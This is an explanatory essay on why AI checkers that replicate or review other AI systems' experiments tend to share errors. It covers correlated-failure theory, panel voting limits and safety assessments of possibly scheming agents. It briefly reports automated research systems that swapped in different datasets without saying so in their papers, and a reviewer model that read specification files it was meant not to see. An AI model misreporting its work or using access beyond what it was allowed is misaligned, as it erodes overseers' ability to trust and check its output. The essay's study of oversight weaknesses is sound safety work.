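# Correlated errors when one AI system replicates or reviews another's experiments

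## What an independent check is, and what two AI systems can share

A scientific result becomes more credible when somebody else checks it, because the second person probably did not make the first person's mistake. Another laboratory has other instruments, and a referee with different training notices different things. AI systems now write the code for machine learning experiments, launch the training runs and draft the reports, and other AI systems do some of the checking. Two AI systems can be far more alike than two scientists. They may be copies of one model, have learned from much the same text, or work from the same files. Where both are prone to the same mistake, the second system's approval is very weak evidence that the first avoided it.

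Here, the experimenter is the AI system that designed, ran and wrote up the original experiment. A replicator repeats the experiment or the analysis and compares the results. A reviewer judges the report, the code or the logs without redoing the experiment. A checker is either a replicator or a reviewer. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a base model or a training recipe, such as Anthropic's Claude models.

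This became a practical matter in 2026. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. The company cautions that part of the rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). At Anthropic, Claude "led" 26% of the AI research and development work that the company measured in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level prompt, with human oversight. Anthropic concedes that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

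### An experiment with a leak

In an invented example, an agent tests a method of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) meant to make a language model less deceptive. On 1,000 test questions that tempt a model to deceive, the model gives 300 deceptive answers before fine-tuning and 120 afterwards. The agent reports that the method cut the rate of deceptive answers from 30% to 12%.

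Of the 1,000 test questions, 600 also appear in the fine-tuning data with honest answers, and the model has largely memorised them. It gives 12 deceptive answers (2%) on those 600 questions and 108 (27%) on the 400 it has never seen. If the starting rate was 30% on both groups, the method reduced deception on new questions by about three percentage points, while the agent claims a reduction of eighteen. This is data leakage, an overlap between training and test material that inflates a score. The agent did not make up its result, since its code did print an overall rate of 12%.

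### Four ways to check it

The easiest check is to rerun the same code on the same files. A replicator that does this gets 12%, within random variation. The rerun would have caught an invented number, a copying error or a result that depended on one lucky run. It cannot catch the leak, because the leak is in the files, so a flawless rerun looks like strong confirmation of a wrong conclusion.

Writing new code from the paper is sometimes a better check. Suppose the experimenter's script accidentally put some questions in both files. A replicator that makes its own split from the raw questions will probably get something near 27%, and somebody will ask why. But a replicator that downloads the ready-made files trains on the same 600 questions and gets 12% again, even though it wrote all its own code. Both could truthfully report that they had reimplemented the method from scratch.

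A reviewer with only the report sees a sensible method and a plausible number. To find the leak, it has to open the two data files and look for questions that appear in both, which is quick once somebody thinks of it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much it helps to have more than the report. They had a language model look for methodological flaws in the work of automated research systems. It classified 51% of cases correctly with the finished paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. The two research systems they studied did not train on test data, but they sometimes replaced the supplied dataset with a subsample or with data they had made themselves, and some of the resulting papers did not mention the change.

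Reading, though, can expose an argument that does not follow, which rerunning an experiment cannot do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of model use was too small and too coarse for Anthropic to rely on as heavily as it did.

Another check uses new data. Someone writes 1,000 new questions after fine-tuning and puts them to the model, which answers about 27% of them deceptively. This is the best check for this particular flaw because it works even if nobody suspects a leak. It does not reveal the cause, since the new questions may just be harder. It also doesn't catch a faulty automatic grader if the same grader decides which of the new answers count as deceptive.

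Researchers define these checks differently. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a study of agents in social science, reserves "replicability" for similar methods applied to new data. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce 100 machine learning papers, sorts the papers by what the original researchers released. The agent may only have to run what was released, or it may have to retrain the model, or write the code as well. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) uses a continuous scale based on how many functions are missing from the original code. So when a developer announces that an AI system "replicated" a finding, readers need to know what the system received to tell which kind of check it performed.

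### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

A checker can err by approving work that is wrong (false acceptance) or by rejecting work that is sound (false rejection). Counting either kind of error requires the ground truth, meaning the correct answer from a source other than the models under test.

Suppose a checker reviews 100 reports, of which 80 are sound and 20 are flawed. It approves 72 of the sound reports and 5 of the flawed ones. Its false acceptance rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%, and its false rejection rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. The checker is useful because only about 6.5% of the 77 reports it approves are flawed, compared with 20% of the original 100.

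Suppose a second checker with the same two rates reviews the 77 approved reports. If its mistakes are independent of the first checker's, it will approve about a quarter of the 5 flawed reports, so one or two will remain. It will also wrongly reject about seven more sound ones. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first checker, it will approve all 77, and the second check will add nothing. Most real pairs presumably fall between these extremes. Error correlation is the degree to which two systems err on the same items more often than their separate error rates would produce by chance. A shared blind spot is a type of error that both systems tend to miss.

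The second checker's seventy-seven approvals look the same whether they come from a careful system with the same gaps as the first or from one that approves everything. Many experiments in this field therefore use planted errors, which are mistakes that researchers insert into a paper, program or solution to see which checkers find them.

False rejection is easy to overlook, but it is a serious problem with AI replicators. For now, an AI system often fails to replicate a result because of its own shortcomings. In tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, the best agent reproduced only 41% of the papers whose code, data and trained models were all public. Failed attempts used on average 29% of their computing budget, which suggests that many of the agents stopped early.

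### What the two systems can share

In the leaked experiment, the error passes from one system to the other through the dataset, which is one of nine things an experimenter and a checker can share.

| What both may share | How a mistake gets across | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) | The checker is the experimenter over again | The product's name; not always the model behind it |
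| Base model (the network before its developer adapts it) | Gaps from early training can persist in each descendant | Sometimes, for models with public weights; seldom for others |
| Training data | Both learned the same falsehood, or never met the same fact | Hardly ever in full |
| Outputs of a common teacher model | Both imitate a third model's errors | Only if the developers disclose it |
| Post-training (the later stage that shapes a model's habits) | Both learned to approve of tidy, confident reports | The broad method at most |
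| Prompt | Both follow the same instruction to look at statistics and ignore the data files | Yes, if the researchers publish it |
| Code | The faulty splitting script runs twice | Yes, if the researchers release it |
| Dataset | The same 600 questions leak again | Yes, if the researchers release it |
| The experimenter's written reasoning | The checker starts from the experimenter's explanation | Yes, if someone kept and published the logs |

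Two models can share weights, a base model, training data, teacher outputs or post-training, but outsiders mostly have to guess whether they do. Brand names can mislead them. In a small study of AI code review, Zietsman (2026) used four reviewers that appeared to come from four companies, but one of them, Amazon Q, ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude, so two of the four were based on Claude. Those two still performed differently on a planted error in a rule for ship identification numbers, which one caught in all five attempts and the other in none. Models with a common origin may therefore make the same errors, but how strongly their errors are correlated has to be measured.

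Whoever arranges the check decides which prompt, code, dataset and written reasoning the two systems share, but can still let information through by accident. Zietsman meant to withhold the specification from the reviewers, but discovered that Google's Gemini had found the specification files on the computer and read them before answering. In an earlier round, comments in the code stated the rule that the code broke, so the reviewer only had to compare the two.

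A replicator that receives more of the original procedure is more likely to finish, but it can also inherit more of the original mistakes. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) packaged machine learning experiments with cleaned-up code, a ready environment, launch scripts and a guide, and found that agents in fresh sessions reproduced results less often when any of these was missing. Code and environment mattered most. The full package is ideal for checking whether the published code produces a published number, but it is close to the worst choice for checking whether the fine-tuning method reduces deception, because it includes the 600 leaked questions.

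### Missing it, favouring it, believing it

People often say that an AI system "goes easy" on another one's work, and this runs together three failures with different remedies.

The checker may miss the same error. It never occurs to it to compare the test questions with the training file, just as it never occurred to the experimenter. Zietsman planted a mistake of this sort in a function for aircraft fuel reserves, where the values for jet and piston aircraft had changed places. Claude approved the code in all five attempts and stated the swapped values as the official rule. OpenAI's Codex missed it five times as well, while Gemini caught it every time. All four reviewers always missed a rule about medical diagnosis codes, so a different developer's model is no guarantee. (These are five errors of one researcher's choosing, and he calls the results directional.)

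The checker may also be able to notice a weakness in a report but score it generously because the prose and code resemble what the checker would have produced. This is usually called self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own or its model family's output higher than the quality warrants.

The checker may also miss an error because it trusts the experimenter. For example, if the experimenter wrongly states that "we removed all duplicates between training and test data", the checker may accept this without verifying it. This can happen with any pair of systems, however different, and with people too.

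Changing one thing at a time can distinguish the three causes. If the checker finds the leak once the reassuring sentence is deleted, the author's account had misled it. If the score drops when a model from another family rewrites the report with the same content, familiarity accounted for part of the original score. If the checker still misses the leak after both changes, but a different model spots it immediately, the checker has a blind spot.

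Several projects avoid taking an AI agent's claims on trust. Salunkhe and colleagues instruct their AI auditor to treat an agent's final report as a set of unverified claims and to trace each number to the run that produced it. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, similarly accept a replication as complete only if the evidence in the agent's files supports it, regardless of the agent's closing message. These are good rules, but they would not help much here because the 12% traces back to a genuine run.

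### Who checks, and whether the errors coincide

"Independent" has two meanings in this debate, and a check can be independent in one sense but not the other. Organisational independence depends on whether the people running the check answer to the experimenter's employer, who pays them, and who decides what they may publish. Statistical independence means that two systems' mistakes coincide no more often than they would by chance.

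METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates organisational independence and its limits. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR takes no payment for such work, but that AI companies give it access and free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Anthropic had the right to redact, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that METR was completely free to form its own conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work harder for others to check.

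None of this settles whether the two systems make the same errors. In a separate post about Anthropic's figures on how far AI speeds up its researchers, METR's Thomas Kwa mentions that Claude checked the mathematics and that no second human did. The mathematics may well be right, but an outside organisation examining Anthropic's claims relied on Anthropic's own model for the second check of that part of the work.

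The reverse is just as possible. A team inside the company that ran the leaky experiment could give it to another developer's model, withhold the original report and write new test questions. That team would still have a boss who likes the 12% result, and it might never publish what it found, but it would very likely find the leak. Anyone can look up who employs a checker, but learning whether two systems fail on the same things requires giving both the same items, with known answers, and counting the ones both get wrong.

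## The theory of checkers that err together

Suppose two AI checkers read the same 1,000 flawed reports and each approves 200 of them, a false acceptance rate (or miss rate) of 20%. Both would approve 40 of the reports, or 4%, if their misses were independent, and all 200 if their misses were identical. The correlation between their misses is enough to calculate where a real pair falls between those figures.

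### Two checkers

Give a checker a 1 for every error it misses and a 0 for every error it catches. The phi coefficient, φ, is the ordinary correlation between the two checkers' columns of ones and zeros, which means their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Call the miss rates m1 and m2. For ones and zeros the covariance is the joint miss rate minus m1·m2, and the standard deviations are √(m1(1−m1)) and √(m2(1−m2)). Rearranging gives:

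joint miss rate = m1·m2 + φ·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

The first term is the joint miss rate under independence, and the second is the increase from correlated misses. When each checker misses 20%, the square root is 0.16, so a φ of 0.4 gives a joint miss rate of 0.04 + 0.064, or 10.4%.

A correlation of 0.4 makes the second checker much less useful here. It catches 80% of errors overall but only 48% of those the first checker missed, which are the errors it was added to catch. Of the 200 flawed reports that get past the first checker, 104 also get past the second.

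The choice of checkers should depend on their miss rates as well as φ. If the first checker misses 20% of errors and the second misses only 5%, all of which the first also misses, their overlap is as large as it can be. But φ is only 0.46, because two checkers with different miss rates can't have perfectly correlated misses. Together they miss 5% of errors, while two checkers that each miss 20%, with a φ of 0.1, together miss 5.6%. A very accurate second checker can therefore be worth having even if the first checker also misses every error it misses.

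### Why separate work still fails together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. To make critical software more reliable, they used N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program to the same specification and a vote among the programs' outputs decides the result. They hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why keeping programming teams apart is not enough to make their programs fail independently. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers are chosen at random and work separately, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is the mean of θ², whereas independence would require the square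 of the mean of θ. The difference is the variance of θ, which is positive unless every input is equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee thought that unlikely in most applications.

The same reasoning applies to checkers, with errors in place of inputs. Suppose 80% of errors are easy, such as a mislabelled column, and a checker misses each with probability 0.05. The other 20% are hard, like the leak in the fine-tuning data, and a checker misses each with probability 0.8. The average miss rate is still 20%. For two checkers that do not communicate, the joint miss rate is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.002 + 0.128, or 13%, and almost all of it comes from the hard errors. Their φ is about 0.56.

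Programs can be far from independent even if they rarely fail together. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical but plausible case in which, on about 99% of inputs, no program fails, and at most a tenth of programs fail on any one input. A single program fails about twice in 10,000 runs. Letting five programs vote cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 100, whereas independent failures would have cut it by a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion would take five programs if failures were independent, but takes seventeen in this case.

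Majority voting can also make things worse, because it helps on inputs where fewer than half the programs fail but hurts on inputs where more than half do. In the example with easy and hard errors, a majority vote of three checkers misses 18.5% of errors and a vote of five misses 18.9%. The rate rises towards 20% as the panel grows, because a huge panel catches every easy error and approves every hard one. Eckhardt and Lee built a similar case in which the best number of programs was seven.

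Letting a single objection block a report catches more errors. Under this rule, two checkers miss 13% of errors and five miss 6.6%. But somebody has to deal with all the objections. If each of five checkers independently rejects 10% of sound reports, at least one will object to 41% of them.

Whether two wrong answers match matters more for replicators than for reviewers. The dangerous case for a replicator is getting the same wrong answer as the experimenter. Eckhardt and Lee also counted two different wrong answers as a failure of the whole system, which is reasonable for a flight computer because it can't stop to investigate. A laboratory can investigate, so if the experimenter reports 12%, the replicator gets 19% and the truth is 27%, somebody will probably look for the cause.

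The result is also about averages. It gives the expected joint failure rate for two programmers picked at random from a population, and a particular pair may do much better. Their programs might even have no failing input in common. Eckhardt and Lee point out that one such pair doesn't refute their theorem, any more than two heads in two tosses prove that a coin is biased. The theorem gives someone choosing between two actual AI checkers a reason to expect shared failures, but they still need to measure how often that pair fails together.

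### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers each wrote a program from the same requirements, and every program went through one million automated tests. If failures were independent, several programs would very rarely have failed on the same input. This happened often enough for Knight and Leveson to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Their conclusion, which the engineering writer Jack Ganssle quotes on his blog, applies only to "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment".

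Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of these supporters of making inaccurate statements about their work. They describe the experiment as a test of one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent.

That description matters because people on both sides could easily confuse the claim that separately written programs fail independently with the claim that several programs are more reliable than one. The first was false for these twenty-seven programs, but the second can still be true, as Eckhardt and Lee's factor of 100 illustrates. Later analysts used the Knight and Leveson data to argue for letting three programs vote, and others disputed how far the advantage extends.

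Twenty-seven solutions to one problem are weak evidence about software in general, and even weaker evidence about AI. But two copies of one language model start out with much more in common than the different people who wrote these solutions separately.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that cost used to confine N-version programming mostly to safety-critical systems, and that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models can write many implementations of a specification. Anyone who gets ten versions from one model and takes a vote assumes that the versions fail independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson rejected for human programmers.

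If keeping teams apart isn't enough, the next idea is to make them work differently. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) describes an extension of Eckhardt and Lee's model in which a higher authority forces the teams to use different languages or methods. An input that is hard under one method may be easy under another. The joint failure rate is then the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance between the two patterns of difficulty, which, unlike a variance, can be negative.

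For example, suppose half of all errors are in the data and half are in the statistics. Checker A opens the data files and misses 5% of data errors but 35% of statistical ones. Checker B has the opposite strengths. Each misses 20% overall. Two checkers like A would both miss 6.25% of errors. A and B would both miss 0.05 × 0.35, or 1.75%, less than half the 4% that independent checkers would miss. Popov and Littlewood think such negative covariance is unlikely in practice, but it is still something to aim for.

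Fixing faults can make programs less diverse in how they fail. In back-to-back testing, engineers run two programs on the same inputs and look for disagreements. This makes each program more reliable, but the failures that survive tend to be ones the two share. Something similar might happen to AI checkers if their developers all correct them against the same public test sets. Each checker would get better, but a larger share of its remaining mistakes would be ones the other checkers also make.

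### Panels and effective votes

People who use AI panels often appeal to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the usual statement: if every voter is better than chance and votes independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority on a panel of three is right 89.6% of the time, and on a panel of nine about 98%.

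Those figures depend almost entirely on the checkers erring independently across the actual mix of cases, including the hard ones. In the easy-and-hard example, each checker is right 80% of the time, well above chance, yet a panel of a thousand is no more accurate than a single checker.

A standard way to express the damage is the effective number of votes. Suppose k votes each have variance v, and every pair has correlation φ. The variance of their average is (v/k)·(1 + (k−1)φ). The average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

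effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k−1)φ)

As k grows this approaches 1/φ and never gets past it.

| Checkers on the panel | Effective votes, φ = 0.2 | Effective votes, φ = 0.4 | Effective votes, φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.67 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.92 | 1.47 |
| 9 | 3.46 | 2.14 | 1.55 |
| No limit | 5.00 | 2.50 | 1.67 |

When the correlation between checkers' errors (φ) is 0.4, going from five checkers to nine nearly doubles the cost but adds the equivalent of about a fifth of an independent vote. Keeping five checkers and lowering φ to 0.2 adds almost a whole vote.

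The formula assumes that every pair of checkers is equally correlated. Kohli, who applies it to a panel of nine judges, therefore compares it with a second estimate without this assumption, the number of judges divided by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. A more serious limitation is that the effective number of votes describes how noisy the panel's average is, and a panel can have little noise and still be wrong. With the easy and hard errors, φ is 0.56 and the formula allows up to 1.8 effective votes, but a majority vote among many checkers does no better than a single checker.

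### A floor under the majority's error

To get from correlation to accuracy, one needs some account of how the errors arise. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a one-factor model, which is also common in the analysis of credit risk. On each item, checker i has a hidden score:

Zᵢ = √ρ·W + √(1−ρ)·εᵢ

Each checker's score combines W, which is common to the whole panel, and εᵢ, which belongs to that checker. Both are drawn from a standard normal distribution. A checker is right if its score falls below Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This cutoff makes each checker right with probability p. A high W means the item is misleading for every checker, and the latent correlation ρ determines how much W affects each score.

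In a very large panel the private parts average out. More than half the members are wrong exactly when √ρ·W is above the cutoff. For p greater than one half, the majority's error therefore falls as the panel grows, but never below:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

If p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the cutoff is 0.84 and √ρ is 0.775. This ρ is close to the average that Li and Hai estimated between openly available models from different families. With an unlimited number of checkers, the majority errs when W is above 0.84/0.775, or about 1.09, which happens 13.9% of the time. One checker errs 20% of the time, so using unlimited checkers instead of one removes less than a third of the error.

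Li and Hai prove that when checkers' votes are positively correlated on both good and bad work, every rule that uses only the votes has some minimum expected loss above zero, however large the panel. Getting below that minimum requires information that the votes don't contain, which a checker might get by opening the data files, for example.

The latent correlation ρ between checkers' hidden scores is easy to confuse with the observed correlation φ between their recorded hits and misses. φ is lower because reducing a score to a hit or a miss discards information. A checker that barely misses an error is recorded the same way as one that was nowhere near finding it. If ρ is 0.6 and each of two checkers misses 20% of errors, φ is about 0.37 and both miss about 9.9% of them.

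The gap between ρ and φ also depends on the miss rate. A ρ of 0.6 gives a φ of about 0.41 when checkers miss half of all errors and about 0.27 when they miss 5%. A pair of checkers can therefore seem more independent on an easy test only because both rarely miss errors there.

The formula for the effective number of votes requires φ, and the formula for the error floor requires ρ. Using φ, 0.37, in the error floor formula would give 8.3% instead of the correct 13.9%. Researchers can estimate ρ from recorded votes with the tetrachoric correlation, but this fails for checkers that approve or reject nearly everything. Li and Hai could not estimate it for such models.

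Nobody has shown that AI errors have this bell-shaped structure. The easy-and-hard example has a miss rate of 20% and a φ of 0.56. A one-factor model with those values puts the floor at about 17%, but the true floor is 20%. Li and Hai tested how well such models predict a panel's losses on new items from the same benchmarks. A model that assumed independence accounted for 84% of the variation in losses, a one-factor model for 91%, and a model with a separate correlation for each pair of checkers for 97%. Including one common factor therefore improves the predictions, but some pairs evidently have more in common than others.

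### When everybody agrees

A unanimous panel usually deserves more trust than a divided one, but its agreement can be badly misleading when the members share a source of error.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, present an exact model of nine voters. In ordinary cases, each voter is independently wrong 20% of the time, and the majority is wrong 1.96% of the time. If something misleads the whole group in one case out of ten, such as a faulty document that everyone retrieved, and each voter is wrong 80% of the time in those cases, the majority's overall error rate rises to 11.57%.

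If the shared source is a little more misleading, so that voters who rely on it are wrong 90% of the time, unanimous verdicts are wrong in 24.28% of cases, about twice the 11.75% error rate for all verdicts. This happens because complete agreement is more likely when the source misleads voters. Nine voters who are each wrong 90% of the time all agree on the wrong answer 39% of the time, whereas nine who are each right 80% of the time all agree on the right answer only 13% of the time.

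This changes which verdicts are worth an extra check. Krishnamaneni and Kurni compare ways of allocating the same number of extra checks, about one for every four cases. In the more misleading scenario, checking the closest votes reduces the error to 9.98%, and checking at random reduces it to 9.41%. Prioritizing the cases where a check is expected to help most, which here means starting with the unanimous ones, reduces it to 6.73%.

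These results all assume a verifier that errs only 2% of the time, even on the cases that fooled everyone else. Krishnamaneni and Kurni also try a verifier that always fails on those cases, in the milder scenario where each misled voter is wrong 80% of the time. Sending every verdict to it produces an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than the 11.57% without any verifier. The figures are calculated from invented error rates and don't measure how often real agents share a faulty source. They do show that a verifier's average accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness, which depends on how accurate it is when the others fail.

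Li and Hai conclude that near-unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a moderate majority if checkers' errors are more strongly correlated on bad work than on good work. In their model, the best rule can even be to reject a report that almost every checker approves.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Safety decisions usually depend on more than one report, and a whole body of research can have the same problem as a panel. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either, but worry that these agents could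 still produce a confident and wrong assessment.

One account traces correlated uncertainty to three sources. First, AI agents may share weights, architectures and training data, or may have learned the same biases from a shared reward model, which scores outputs during training. Second, human reviewers share systematic biases. Third, research can rest on the same assumptions, methods and concepts whoever carries it out. Using a checker from another developer may help with the first source, but it does little about the third if the new checker accepts the same framework.

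Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers are treated as independent evidence, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten may assume the same wrong theory of how AI agents behave. The example includes no numbers.

Suppose each paper reports a test that a safe agent always passes and a scheming agent passes one time in three. A pass then favours safety by 3 to 1. If the tests are independent, ten passes favour it by 59,049 (3¹⁰) to 1.

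Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in that case every agent passes all ten tests, whether or not it is scheming. A safe agent still always passes. A scheming agent passes all ten with probability 0.8 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.2, or just over 0.2. Dividing 1 by this probability gives odds of almost exactly 5 to 1.

| Papers | Odds for safety if independent | Odds with a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong |
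|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |

When papers share an assumption, those after the third add little evidence. If someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of scheming, ten independent papers would reduce it to about one in 530,000, while ten papers that share the assumption would reduce it only to about one in 46. That is a large difference for a deployment decision, and it can arise even if each paper is sound by its own standards.

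The 20% is invented, and the calculation depends on what happens when the theory fails. If the tests then gave random results, with every agent passing each one half the time, ten passes in a row would be very unlikely. Seeing them would be good evidence that the theory was right, and the odds would be about 3,800 to 1. The low ceiling appears when a broken test usually gives a "safe" result, which is plausible for any test for signs of scheming, because a test that checks the wrong place will find none.

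In the example, an eleventh paper of the same kind would add almost nothing, but one that provides 3:1 evidence without relying on the theory would raise the odds from 5:1 to 15:1. Testing the theory itself could be better still, since reducing the doubt about it from 20% to 5% would raise the ceiling on the odds to 20:1.

In practice, the assessor has no list of the assumptions that papers share. Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them are correlated, so checking every pair would not be enough. The pattern of dependence can also change abruptly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once. Combining the papers is easier if the assessor relies on a few key ones, but if an agent chooses them, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement about what is important.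 Bowkis and colleagues consider one technique from safety engineering promising, in which analysts draw networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on which.

### Whether AI research is worse off than human research

Human scientists share assumptions too, since they read the same textbooks and defer to the same authorities. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled. Knight and Leveson's programmers also made correlated errors. Correlation among AI systems is therefore a reason to distrust AI research only if it is worse than the correlation among humans.

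Bowkis and colleagues argue that it probably is, for five reasons. The most direct is that shared weights, data and training add correlations that human research does not have. Second, the volume of AI research leaves more room for complicated dependencies that nobody spots. Third, developers train agents to produce work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain are disproportionately ones that humans miss. Fourth, agents make mistakes that no human would think to look for. Fifth, some future arguments may be beyond human understanding.

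The point about training fits Eckhardt and Lee's model. Suppose developers train an experimenter until it makes only the hard errors from the earlier example. Its reports contain fewer errors, but a checker that used to miss 20% of errors now misses 80% of those that remain, and two checkers together miss 64%. Anyone who still relied on the old miss rate would be far too confident in an approval.

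There is less evidence that models err together more than people do. Kohli offers some, from a task of judging how two sentences relate. The effective number of votes was between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators, depending on the dataset, and a little over two for the panel of nine models. However, the human annotators' majority vote also defined the correct answer, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, and labelling sentences is very different from reviewing an experiment. Two specialists from the same school of thought may well make more similar errors than two randomly chosen annotators.

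The argument about unfamiliar mistakes is weaker than it looks, at least as a case against mixed teams of people and AI. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model that it is being tested. They say a human researcher would be unlikely to do this. A human reviewer might well overlook the file name, but a human who repeated the experiment from scratch would probably choose another name and might get a different result. Forced diversity works best when the two sides find different things hard, so mistakes that people don't make strengthen the case for human replicators, even though human reviewers may miss them.

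One reason for optimism is that science can correct itself. In much machine learning research, people who build on a wrong result will usually find that the method doesn't work, and can then go back and find the error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this kind of correction fails in the case they care about most. If an assessment wrongly clears a dangerous agent, the first clear sign of the mistake may be the harm the agent does after release.

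## How often different models make the same mistake

The formulas for joint misses and effective votes require a measured correlation between two checkers' errors. Public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests, make this correlation fairly easy to measure. Some publish every model's answer to every question, so researchers can see which mistakes coincide without running the models themselves.

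### Measuring overlap

How often two models give the same answer is a poor measure of shared mistakes, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions with four options each, and each is right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors. Both are right on about 810 questions. Both are wrong on about 10, and on about three of those they choose the same wrong option by chance. They agree on about 81% of the questions even though they share no weakness.

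Suppose two weaker models each get 600 of 1,000 questions right. Both are right on 500 and both are wrong on 300, and they choose the same wrong option on 200 of those 300. They give the same answer to only 70% of the questions, but their errors overlap heavily.

One way to avoid this problem is to look only at the questions that both models get wrong. On those questions, the accurate pair agrees a third of the time, as expected by chance, and the weaker pair agrees two thirds of the time. This measure leaves out how often both models fail on the same question, so two models could score high on it even if they rarely fail together, as long as they give the same wrong answer when they do.

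Error consistency, which researchers introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, measures whether two models fail on the same questions:

error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. For the weaker pair, c_obs is 0.8 and c_exp is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, so error consistency is (0.8 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.58. When two models are equally accurate, as here, error consistency equals φ.

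Error consistency counts any two wrong answers as a match, even if they differ. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It has the same form, but c_obs is now the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities. On a single question this is the sum, over the options, of the first model's probability for an option times the second's, and c_obs is the average over all questions. For questions with k options:

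c_exp = a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. If each model puts all its probability on one option, these are just their accuracies. For the weaker pair, c_exp is 0.36 + 0.16/3, or 0.413, and CAPA is (0.70 − 0.413)/(1 − 0.413), or 0.49.

| Measure | Accurate pair, unrelated errors | Weaker pair, overlapping errors |
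|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 81% | 70% |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 33% | 67% |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.58 |
| CAPA | 0 | 0.49 |

Error consistency or φ suits reviewers that only approve or reject, while the agreement rate on wrong answers and CAPA are closer to what matters for replicators. A CAPA of 0.1 or 0.2 doesn't mean that φ is equally low, because CAPA uses probabilities, and even two identical models score below 1 if they are unsure of their answers.

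### Hundreds of models, the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts publicly available models, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong on a Hugging Face question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time. Guessing would produce 13%, because most of those questions have ten options. On HELM's four-option questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM shared wrong answers more often than they would have by guessing.

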